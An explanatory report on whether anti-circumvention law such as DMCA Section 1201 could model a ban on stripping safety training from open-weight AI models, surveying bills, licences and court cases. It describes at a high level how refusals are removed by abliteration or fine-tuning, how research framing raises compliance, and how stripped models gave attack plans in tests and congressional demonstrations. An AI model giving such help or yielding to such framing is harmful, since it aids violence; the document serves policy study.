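# Anti-circumvention law as a model for banning the removal of safeguards from open-weight AI models

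## What would a ban on removing AI safeguards forbid?

Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking or bypassing a protection that someone else has built into a product. The best-known example is the copyright rule against breaking the digital locks on films and software. Related rules cover devices that switch off a vehicle's emission controls, the conversion of firearms, and changes to medical devices. Some artificial intelligence models raise a similar problem because their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests and then publish them as files, and anyone who downloads the files can remove the refusals. A removal ban is a law that would forbid removing them, or forbid supplying the tools for doing so or the altered models. Whether the older laws offer a good pattern for such a ban depends on exactly what it would forbid, which in turn depends on how refusals get into a model.

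### How refusals get in, and how they come out

A language model produces text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and learns grammar, chemistry and programming in the process. A model published at this point is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained when to refuse.

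Safety training comes afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, describes large numbers of workers who instruct models when and how to refuse a request. The developer adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely answer to a request for, say, a bomb recipe. This is one use of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Safety training changes how the model responds to questions about explosives but mostly leaves what it learned about them intact. Developers can also add safeguards by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by using separate filter programs to block bad requests and answers.

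Who can undo these safeguards depends on where the model runs. People who use ChatGPT or Claude send text to a company's servers and get text back, but have no access to the weights. The protections of such hosted models run on the provider's side, where users cannot modify them, as the law firm Akerman noted in a May 2026 client alert. Users can still try jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around the safeguards, and some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. But the provider can watch for abuse, fix the weakness for all users at once, or close the account.

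An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the outside filter, which is a separate program. They can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it again or by editing the weights directly, a method known as abliteration. Abliteration works because, as researchers found in 2024, a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A model with its safeguards removed is called a stripped model, and anyone who changes a model that someone else released is called a downstream modifier.

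Current safeguards are easy to defeat. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes tests of 21 popular open-weight models in which researchers could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one. Developers also cannot recall a model after releasing it. A website can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that motivated people can find the model rehosted elsewhere or keep it on their own disks.

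Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study the model, small firms can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The same access also lets people remove the model's safeguards, so a ban would have to separate that kind of modification from the many that almost everyone wants to keep. The stakes rise as open-weight models become more capable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

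### How many stripped models there are

Most publicly available models with their safeguards removed are on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models. NPR reported over 6,000 abliterated models there in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, reported "more than 5,000" in September, up from zero in 2023. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, but that figure includes models labeled "uncensored" as well as those labeled "abliterated".

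Other researchers get different totals because they count different things. Lin, Li and colleagues, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, well before the recent surge in abliteration. The count in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is probably the most useful for lawmakers because it separates people who strip safeguards from models from those who redistribute the results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, the firm found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 copies repackaged by other accounts, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. It identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistributed. Most producers (61%) had published a single model, while three redistributing accounts had published 52% of the copies.

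A ban on removing safeguards would apply to largely different people than a ban on distributing the modified models. Safeguards are removed by many hobbyists, many of whom have done it only once. Distribution is much more concentrated, and most of the accounts involved have never removed a safeguard themselves.

The 10a Labs numbers are rough. An AI classifier sorted the repositories in a single pass, no human checked its accuracy, and the count of models leaves out private collections and Chinese hosting sites such as ModelScope. These flaws are less likely to explain the rise in new originals, from about 89 a month until November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, once a free tool had automated the work. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told The Irish Times (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026) that stripping safeguards used to take a more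 informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person".

### What stripping changes in practice

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, published a pilot test on July 1, 2026 that measured the difference. Its staff listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tried requests from 26 of them on 23 open-weight and four closed models, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test was a single request in English with no follow-up. The testers stated a wish to do harm in some requests, gave no purpose in others, and claimed to be researchers in others.

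*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026) reports tests of 27 models, including two that third parties had stripped of their safeguards and posted for download. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

Two models are a small sample from which to generalize about thousands. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a journal article, evaluated 20 modified models and found a lower compliance rate, though it used a different set of unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and evading regulators. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of requests on average, while 10a Labs cites a figure of 74.1% from the same study for the uncensored models. Removing safeguards evidently increases compliance substantially, though not always to 100%.

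The pilot has other limits, which could make its figures understate or overstate the help a user would get. It made one request per test, which probably understates what a user could get from an intact model by repeatedly rephrasing, and it covered only 26 of 152 kinds of misuse. Its compliance rates also measure only willingness. A stripped model that agrees to every request may still give wrong instructions, and the 89% and 100% figures count bad help the same as good.

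The most awkward result for supporters of a removal ban is that rewording a request can get past intact safeguards. When the testers presented the same request as research, without changing its technical content, the intact models' compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A ban would therefore achieve less than it would if the safeguards it protected were reliable.

### How the issue reached Congress

On April 22, 2026, NCITE's researchers let members of Congress type requests into stripped models at a closed-door session held by the House Committee on Homeland Security. NCITE's account (2026) describes prompts about attacks and explosives. The committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which reprints a news report on the session, adds a comparison from NCITE's research. Users asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on Washington's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary.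 The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked a model for help kidnapping a colleague. He told reporters that the reply took less than three seconds and covered where to look for the victim. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". Gabe Evans of Colorado said the models had even answered a question about making a nuclear bomb.

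The committee invited NCITE back for an all-day exhibition on September 1, this time for all of Congress. Don Bacon of Nebraska, who had not known that abliterated models existed, visited seven laptop stations and discussed with the researchers how to defend against such models. One congressional staffer got a model to produce a plan for a terrorist attack, asked whether to carry it out, and got the answer yes. Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, called the chance to type in an attack and see the result "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

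That is a fair account of why demonstrations work, but it is also a reason for some caution about them. A model's answer to a question about a nuclear bomb is far from enough to build one. According to the published accounts, neither session checked whether the instructions were correct or went beyond what a search engine would find. The sessions did show that the models are free, easy to find and will answer such questions. Gina Ligon, NCITE's director, said of the audience that "they're going to make the laws", but that remark doesn't specify what the laws would contain, and none of the lawmakers in these accounts proposed a particular rule.

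### The five parts of a removal ban

A drafter would have to settle five things, the first being which safeguards to protect. The law could cover safety training alone, or also the separate filters that a user at home never switches on. It could cover every refusal a developer trains into a model, or only those that concern grave harms. The choice matters because people remove safeguards for many reasons. The NPR report mentions users who make pornography with the modified models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. A law that protected every refusal would enforce each company's content preferences. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular removal tool, already objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

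Fine-tuning is a common technique, and it can weaken a model's refusals even when the person doing it doesn't intend that. A ban must therefore either require intent or punish some people who weaken refusals by accident.

A statute could separately forbid supplying software that removes safeguards from models, supplying the resulting models, and selling access to them, which some firms already do. It could forbid one of these without forbidding the others.

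What a ban forbids also depends on its exemptions. Models stripped of their safeguards have lawful uses in cybersecurity research, and police may use them to simulate attacks. The evidence in this debate comes from the same kind of work. Tech Against Terrorism had to run two stripped models to learn what they would do, and NCITE showed several to Congress. Both organizations might have broken the law under a broad ban with no exemption for research.

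Finally, the ban needs a penalty that suits both a student who uploaded one model and an account holder who has posted thousands. The penalty may be a civil fine, a criminal sentence or an order to take the files down, and the drafter must decide whether to count offenses by model, by copy or by download.

Depending on how the drafter fills in these parts, the result is one of several quite different laws:

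- An act ban forbids the tampering itself. A student who strips a downloaded model at home breaks it, even if nobody else ever sees the result.
- A supply ban forbids making, selling or sharing the tools or the stripped models. It would catch an account that compresses the student's model and posts it for others.
- A possession ban forbids having a stripped model at all, so a person who downloads that copy and never runs it commits an offense.
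- An upstream duty falls on the original maker. A developer would, for example, have to try stripping its own model before publishing the weights.

The first three can stand together in one statute. An upstream duty differs because it places a requirement on the developer and does not restrict people who later modify the model. Tech Against Terrorism reports alarming findings but says that it does not want a ban on open models. It says the proportionate place to intervene is in distribution and evaluation, which is closer to a supply ban and an upstream duty than to an act ban. Specialists in open-weight risk have also moved toward an upstream duty. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Developers would have to do more to meet such a duty. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight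 AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests.

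## Which AI laws and licences already forbid removal?

No known law or pending bill in any country directly forbids removing a model's safety training. At least one company openly sells models altered this way. In September 2026 Gizmodo covered a new model from Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup whose website advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The firm built it on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Z.ai had released a month earlier, and left out many of the usual safeguards. It markets the model for offensive cybersecurity work and for testing AI agents.

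Several laws forbid related acts, such as deleting the label that marks a picture as AI-made or adapting an image model to produce child abuse material. Some model licenses go further and forbid disabling any safety measure, though it is doubtful that courts would enforce them.

### Bills in the US Congress

The main AI safety bills in Congress regulate the companies that build the most capable models. Any effect on people who modify a model after its release would be incidental.

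On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, frontier labs would have to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents. Violations would bring civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections, so a state might still be able to ban the removal of safeguards.

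The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, also concentrates on large developers. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the bill aims to give the federal government clear authority to shut down rogue models. A shutdown order can work on a company's servers, but it would do little about copies people have already downloaded.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is much harsher. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that labs would need a permit from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on "advanced" AI. The department's head would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold over time. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison, and employees could be barred from the industry for ten years. Wilkins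 mentions no provision on removing safeguards. Because the bill controls who may develop advanced AI, it would cover someone who strips safeguards from a released model only if the department decides that this counts as development.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, comes closer to forbidding removal. It would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation program before deploying them. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and its definition of deployment includes an open-source release. Someone who removed the safeguards from a very large model and posted it might count as a developer who had deployed an unevaluated system.

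That reading depends on the word "substantially". Removing a model's safeguards changes its behavior a great deal but takes very little work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that argues against restricting open models, points out that the removal uses negligible computing power and so falls below any threshold for a significant modification. A regulator who measured modifications by computing power would therefore exempt the change that a removal ban is meant to prevent. The Senate bill also covers only systems trained with enormous computing power, which leaves out most of the models on Hugging Face. Its remedy is an evaluation, so it would not protect the original safeguards as such.

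Outside Congress, an article in Tech Policy Press argues that the US government's review of AI risks should cover open-weight models, and that the law should forbid those that fail. Hosting sites and cloud companies would enforce the rule. The article addresses the objection that reviewing an intact model reveals little about the stripped version a criminal would use. It cites Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, who told a stripped Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. The proposal is a supply ban, but it would apply to any dangerous model, including one that never had safeguards.

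### Laws that protect a label

The closest thing to a removal ban already in force is China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on September 1, 2025. The Measures cover both labels that people can see or hear in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the metadata (descriptive information stored in the file). Article 10 forbids organizations and individuals from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing these labels, and from providing tools or services that help others do so.

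A single article thus contains both an act ban and a supply ban, and it applies to everyone, including home users. The Measures set no penalties of their own. The internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities handle violations under whichever existing laws apply.

China's rule only forbids removing a label "maliciously", so it doesn't cover a person who loses one by cropping a picture or converting a file. A ban on removing safeguards would need a similar limit for people who accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it. The Chinese rule also has an exception for users who ask a service for content without the visible label. The service may agree if its contract makes the user responsible for labeling and it keeps records for at least six months, which leaves an identifiable person responsible for the file.

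California also protects labels, but mostly by placing duties on developers. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942 of 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must place a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the systems produce, and must offer users a visible one. These duties do not apply to text.

The licensing rules are the part most relevant to tampering. A developer that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A developer that breaks the law owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Public lawyers can seek a court order against the licensee, along with their legal costs.

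This arrangement suits a business with a few hundred corporate customers, but not open-weight models, because their developer usually doesn't know who has a copy or what they have done with it. The developer may also be unable to revoke the license. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable.

A 2025 amendment, AB 853, partly fills that gap. It moved the start of the original duties to August 2, 2026, and added rules for other companies from January 2027. Large online platforms must not knowingly strip out data about where content came from, as far as technically feasible. Websites that offer model weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to add the required disclosures.

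The rule for download sites is the closest American model for a supply ban on stripped models. If it protected refusals instead of disclosures, Hugging Face would have to take down any model it knew had been stripped. Proving knowledge would often be easy, since uploaders advertise thousands of these models as "abliterated" or "uncensored". An inspector can check a file for a disclosure by opening it, but it would be harder to prove that a model's refusals had been removed, because even an intact model refuses some wordings of a request and answers others.

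### Laws that target one kind of output

Other rules apply based on what a model was built to produce, regardless of whether anyone removed a safeguard. The clearest example is Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI image generator made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

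The word "adapt" extends the offense to people who modify a model someone else made. A person who downloads a lawful image model and fine-tunes it on abuse images commits the offense, and so does someone who keeps a copy of the result. The UK has therefore already adopted bans on making, supplying and possessing one class of altered model, with a defense for authorized testers. The prosecution has to prove only what the model is for, not that the original model had safeguards or that the defendant removed them.

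The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a narrower American version for state legislatures, the *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act* (2025). Under the act, developing or distributing an application "specifically designed" to create or promote child pornography would be a third-degree felony if the defendant intended or knew that others would use it for that purpose. A parallel offense covers applications designed to promote self-harm. Both offenses exempt authorized police work and genuine research with appropriate safeguards and oversight.

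The draft also exempts a developer whose application produces such material solely because of what a user typed, if the developer did not mean to encourage it. This exemption would protect most people who strip safeguards from general-purpose models, because they could say, often truthfully, that they removed refusals on every subject and had no particular crime in mind. Another provision bars state agencies from requiring any review of a model before its release, so adopting the whole draft would also make it harder for agencies to impose an upstream duty.

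The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. It would also make companies liable for offering a product or service "primarily designed" to make such copies, or one with only limited commercial use apart from that. Both tests come from the ban on circumvention tools in copyright law, where they distinguish devices for breaking digital locks from ordinary computers that can also break them.

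If a removal ban used the borrowed test, it would probably catch removal tools more reliably than stripped models, even though the models are what an attacker needs. Software whose only function is to find and delete a model's refusals has an obvious primary purpose. A stripped model is a less clear case because it can still translate a letter or fix a spreadsheet, and most of what it does is lawful. Its seller would argue that it is primarily designed as a general assistant.

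A broader British proposal would have avoided this problem by focusing on a chatbot's output. The law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that the House of Lords approved on March 18, 2026. They would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, the offence would also cover pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Suppliers would have to assess and address the risks before making a chatbot available in the UK, and offenders could go to prison for up to five years.

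Anyone who offered a stripped model to the British public as a chatbot would run a high risk under that wording. A company whose intact model could be jailbroken with a cleverly phrased request might also run that risk, and the results in the first section suggest that such jailbreaks would be common. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content, to AI services. It is unclear whether the Lords' offence survived, because RPC was already using the title "Crime and Policing Act 2026" in June but described the amendments as still facing the House of Commons.

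### Licenses that forbid disabling safety measures

Private licenses come closer than any of these statutes to protecting all of a model's refusals. Meta's acceptable use policy for its recent Llama models forbids users from intentionally circumventing or removing usage restrictions or other safety measures, or helping others do so. This ban covers safety training on every subject. A user who breaks the policy can lose the license and must then delete the model.

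Not every developer imposes such a term. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets people modify the model for any purpose. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is equally permissive on this point. People who want to strip a model of its safeguards can start with one of these. Meta's term has also had little visible effect, since The Irish Times has reported on people stripping Meta's models in minutes.

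Stanford law professor Mark Lemley and Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that such terms may have little legal force. A license is permission to do something the owner could otherwise forbid. Software owners usually get that power from copyright, which protects creative expression by human authors. A model's weights are numbers produced by an automated training process, so copyright probably does not cover them. If it doesn't, Meta may have no rights in the weights to license.

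Meta could still sue for breach of contract. Lemley and Henderson think that claim could also fail, because federal copyright law overrides some state contract claims that would recreate copyright where Congress did not grant it. They also think that the laws against computer hacking and circumventing digital locks offer developers little help. When they wrote, developers had suspended some users' accounts, but none had sued over these terms for damages or an injunction.

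The best reply is that courts have sometimes enforced contracts over material that nobody owned. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the telephone listings in a database sold on CD, but still held the buyer to a license that prohibited commercial use. A promise not to disable safety measures arguably has a better chance of being enforced than that license did, since it restricts conduct that copyright law does not address. Lemley and Henderson themselves expect terms on responsible use to fare better than terms that stop customers from building competing products. Other courts have been less willing to enforce such contracts. In 2022, another appeals court held that copyright law overrode a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms.

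Even if Meta won that argument, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, for example by clicking "accept" on Meta's download page. Someone who gets a stripped copy from a stranger's account may never have seen the terms. Meta would also struggle to show what it had lost when a hobbyist altered a free model. The term is more practical outside court, as a reason for a hosting site to take a model down. Three accounts were responsible for about half of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs counted, so a few takedowns could have some effect, but the license does not oblige the site to make them.

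Lemley and Henderson's conclusion partly favors a removal ban, because they want legislatures rather than companies to decide which uses of AI are bad enough to forbid. A statute would also reach people who never accepted a license. But they regard the weakness of private terms as partly a good thing, since strict terms can deter honest research and give companies control over something they do not own. A statute that protected whatever safety measures a developer chose would restore that control.

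Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio downloads a Qwen3 text model, strips out its refusals and posts the result on Hugging Face. China forbids deleting labels, which the hobbyist has not done. California's duty on download sites concerns only missing disclosures. The British offence on abuse images does not apply because the model cannot generate images, and the NO FAKES Act would apply only if the model's main purpose were to imitate real people. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence permits the change. Stripping the refusals from a Llama model would have broken Meta's terms, but Meta would have to sue, and no developer had tried that kind of lawsuit as of Lemley and Henderson's article.

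## How does copyright's anti-circumvention law work?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, forbids people to break the digital locks on films, music, software and other copyrighted works. Copyright owners could already sue anyone who copied a film unlawfully, but lawsuits were expensive and digital copies cost almost nothing to make. Owners therefore put locks on their works, and Congress made breaking them illegal. Section 1201 probably does not cover AI safeguards, but it is the obvious starting point for a ban on removing them, because it prohibits both breaking a lock and supplying the means to do so, and courts have spent a quarter of a century arguing over its wording.

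### The three bans

Under the act ban, which comes first in the statute reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Lawyers call such a measure an access control, and one example is encryption that stops a film from playing on an unapproved machine. The ban has exemptions for some research, and every three years the Librarian of Congress can lift it for particular uses.

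The first supply ban covers tools for breaking access controls. Nobody may make, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a product or service that meets any one of three tests:

- Its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
- The supplier markets it for circumvention, or knowingly works with someone who does.

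Because meeting one test is enough, a seller who advertises a general-purpose program as a lock-breaker can violate the law even if the program has many other uses. The tests are at issue in a long-running dispute over Yout, a website that saves YouTube videos as files. According to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*, the American record companies' trade group says Yout meets all three because it exists to let users save copies, earns its money from that function, and advertises itself as a stream recorder under a name made of YouTube's first four letters.

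The second supply ban applies the same three tests to tools for breaking copy controls, which let a person see or hear a work but limit what the person can do with it. The law does not ban the act of breaking a copy control. A critic who has bought a film may have a lawful reason to copy a scene from it, since US copyright law permits some copying as fair use. An act ban would punish that critic, and it would add little against unlawful copying because the studio can already sue for infringement. It is a little strange that the critic may break the copy control but nobody may sell the critic a program for doing so.

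Safety training is more like a copy control than an access control. A person who downloads an open-weight model has the whole model, and its refusals limit what they can get it to do. A legislature that followed the copyright pattern closely would ban tools for removing safety training but would not ban a hobbyist from removing it at home.

The same chapter also required makers of VHS recorders to build in a particular copy-control technology, so that the machines would not make watchable copies of protected tapes. In return, Congress limited how film and television companies could use that technology. They could apply it to rented tapes and pay-per-view films, for example, but could not use it to block home recording of ordinary free broadcasts. A ban on removing AI safeguards could include a similar bargain, with the law protecting a model's refusals only on listed subjects.

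### Penalties

Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the defendant to stop and can have the offending devices destroyed. The plaintiff may claim its actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. These run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, offer or service. A judge can triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or reduce it to nothing for a defendant who had no reason to know the conduct was illegal.

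Because damages are counted per act, ten thousand acts of circumvention would cost at least $2 million. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Google sought damages at these rates from SerpApi, a firm of about 42 people that sells access to Google's search results. SerpApi had made so many automated queries that the total could have far exceeded its annual revenue.

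Criminal liability is narrower than civil liability, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum for a first offense is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison, and both figures double for later offenses. A hobbyist who gives away a tool will generally risk a lawsuit rather than prison. Under a ban with the same liability rules, so would most people who remove safeguards from AI models and post them for free.

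### DVD encryption and DeCSS

Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system called CSS and gave the decryption keys to licensed player manufacturers. Licensed players showed the film but did not let users copy it. In 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators released DeCSS, a program that decrypted a disc and saved the film as an ordinary file.

Eight studios sued in New York in January 2000. Their main target was Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted DeCSS on the magazine's website but had not written it. The case, *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes*, therefore tested the supply ban. The defense argued that CSS was too weak to control access "effectively". The judge rejected this because the statute defines effectiveness by how a measure works in ordinary use, not by how hard it is to break. The court ordered Corley to remove the program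 and to stop linking to sites that carried it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001 despite a free-speech objection. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under Norwegian law, but two courts acquitted him in 2003.

The order bound Corley but didn't remove the copies of DeCSS on other websites, so the program stayed available. Programmers also wrote other DVD decryption software, some of which works with the popular free player VLC. The supply ban worked much better against businesses. 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software to the public, lost in court in 2004 and closed the same year. VidAngel, a streaming company that decrypted discs with someone else's program, lost an appeal in 2017.

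In February 2024 Nintendo sued Tropic Haze, the company behind Yuzu, a program that let personal computers run Nintendo Switch games. Nintendo argued that Yuzu unlawfully decrypted the games. Within about a week the company agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut the project down, so no court ruled on the merits. But Yuzu's source code was public, and other programmers continued developing copies of it under new names.

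If a ban on removing AI safeguards has a similar record, it will work best against companies that sell models without safeguards or charge to remove them. It will do much less about free tools, especially once they have been out for a few weeks and anyone who wants a copy can make one.

### When a lock counts as an access control

A measure "effectively controls access" if in ordinary use it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. To circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it without that authority. Most of the litigation concerns the first definition.

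The best-known limit comes from *Lexmark v. Static Control Components* (2004). Lexmark's printers exchanged a code with the toner cartridge and rejected the cartridge if the code was wrong. Static Control sold chips that supplied the right code, so that other companies' cartridges would work. Lexmark sued, arguing that the code controlled access to the copyrighted program that ran the printer. The appeals court rejected this argument because anyone who bought a printer could read the program straight from its memory. It compared the code to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock.

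*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) traces the later history of this rule. In 2020 another appeals court applied it to an oil-drilling database. The owner's software would open the database only when a hardware key was plugged into the laptop, but a free program could open it without the key. A different line of cases holds that using another person's password without permission is not circumvention, because the person has gone through the lock in the normal way, even if they had no right to.

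Judge Saylor was deciding whether record companies could add a Section 1201 claim to their suit against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. Suno had used free software to download audio from YouTube as training data. YouTube shows the public a page with a video player but hides the address of the media file behind a changing code called a rolling cipher. Suno argued that anyone can hear the songs on YouTube without paying, so the cipher could only be a copy control, which the law does not forbid bypassing.

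The judge allowed the claim to go ahead. He reasoned that a measure controls access if the ordinary route to a work runs through an authorized process, even a free and easy one. On Suno's theory, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every disc. *Lexmark* did not help Suno, because nobody had suggested a ready way to reach the recordings without YouTube's player.

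Other courts have ruled similarly. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) describes a second court that adopted Saylor's reasoning, and Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports a similar result against Suno's competitor Udio. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* and *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* cover two more companies that failed to get scraping suits dismissed. These are early rulings, in which judges assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true. The appeals court in New York has had the Yout case since 2023 and had not decided it by the spring of 2026. Its ruling could settle the rolling cipher's legal status for the courts under it.

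Plaintiffs have lost when the barrier was only a request, or when they could not connect it to a copyrighted work. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports a decision that a crawler does not violate Section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away. In July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's claims against SerpApi over SearchGuard, a system Google built to keep automated programs out of its search results. PPC Land reports that the judge permanently dismissed the claims about the many results that contain nothing under copyright. Other results include licensed images, but Google had not shown that the images' owners had authorized the use of SearchGuard to protect them, and the judge gave it 21 days to try again on that point.

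Reddit did better against SerpApi in New York with a claim about the same system. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found it plausible that Reddit had authorized Google to protect its posts, because Reddit described specific terms in their agreement. The court also accepted that a measure can control access even if it blocks only bots. But it dismissed Reddit's claim under the second supply ban, because SearchGuard doesn't limit what people do with the posts once they have them.

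### Does a violation need a link to infringement?

Courts disagree about whether someone can violate the access-control rules when nobody infringes a copyright. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain made garage-door openers that responded only to a changing code from an approved remote. Skylink sold a universal remote that got around the code. Customers used it to open their own garages and copied nothing. The Federal Circuit, a specialized appeals court, ruled for Skylink and held that the rules cover only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. Otherwise, a manufacturer could put a little software and a lock in any product and use copyright law to keep out competitors.

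The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used detection software to keep such programs off its servers. The court found that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. It still held MDY liable under the first supply ban, because the statute's text does not require infringement. The liability covered only the live experience of playing on Blizzard's servers. Players already had the game's code, images and sounds on their own computers, so the court followed *Lexmark* and found that Blizzard's software did not control access to them.

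The *Lexmark* court based its decision on the open door and did not settle whether circumvention must be linked to infringement. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that question, and the New York judge in Reddit's case also avoided it, finding a sufficient link in any event.

A removal ban would raise the same choice. Under a rule like *MDY*'s, removing a model's safeguards would be illegal even if its owner only wanted help with a violent novel. Under a rule like *Chamberlain*'s, the government would have to connect the removal to a harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. *Chamberlain*'s rule is fairer to the novelist, but it could be nearly useless against someone who posts a stripped model for strangers to use, since nobody may ever find out what those strangers did with it.

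### Would Section 1201 cover a stripped model?

Anyone suing the hobbyist in Ohio who strips the refusals from a Qwen3 model would first have to show that the refusals control access to a copyrighted work. Henderson and Lemley, who doubt that AI license terms are enforceable, think model weights are probably not copyrightable. If they are right, the claim fails for the same reason as most of Google's case against SerpApi.

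Even if copyright covered the weights, the model's refusals would not control access to them. Anyone with the file can open it and read every number, just as the owner of a Lexmark printer could read its program. A download page that asks for a name and a click on "accept" would not change this, because everyone who completes it receives a file they can read in full.

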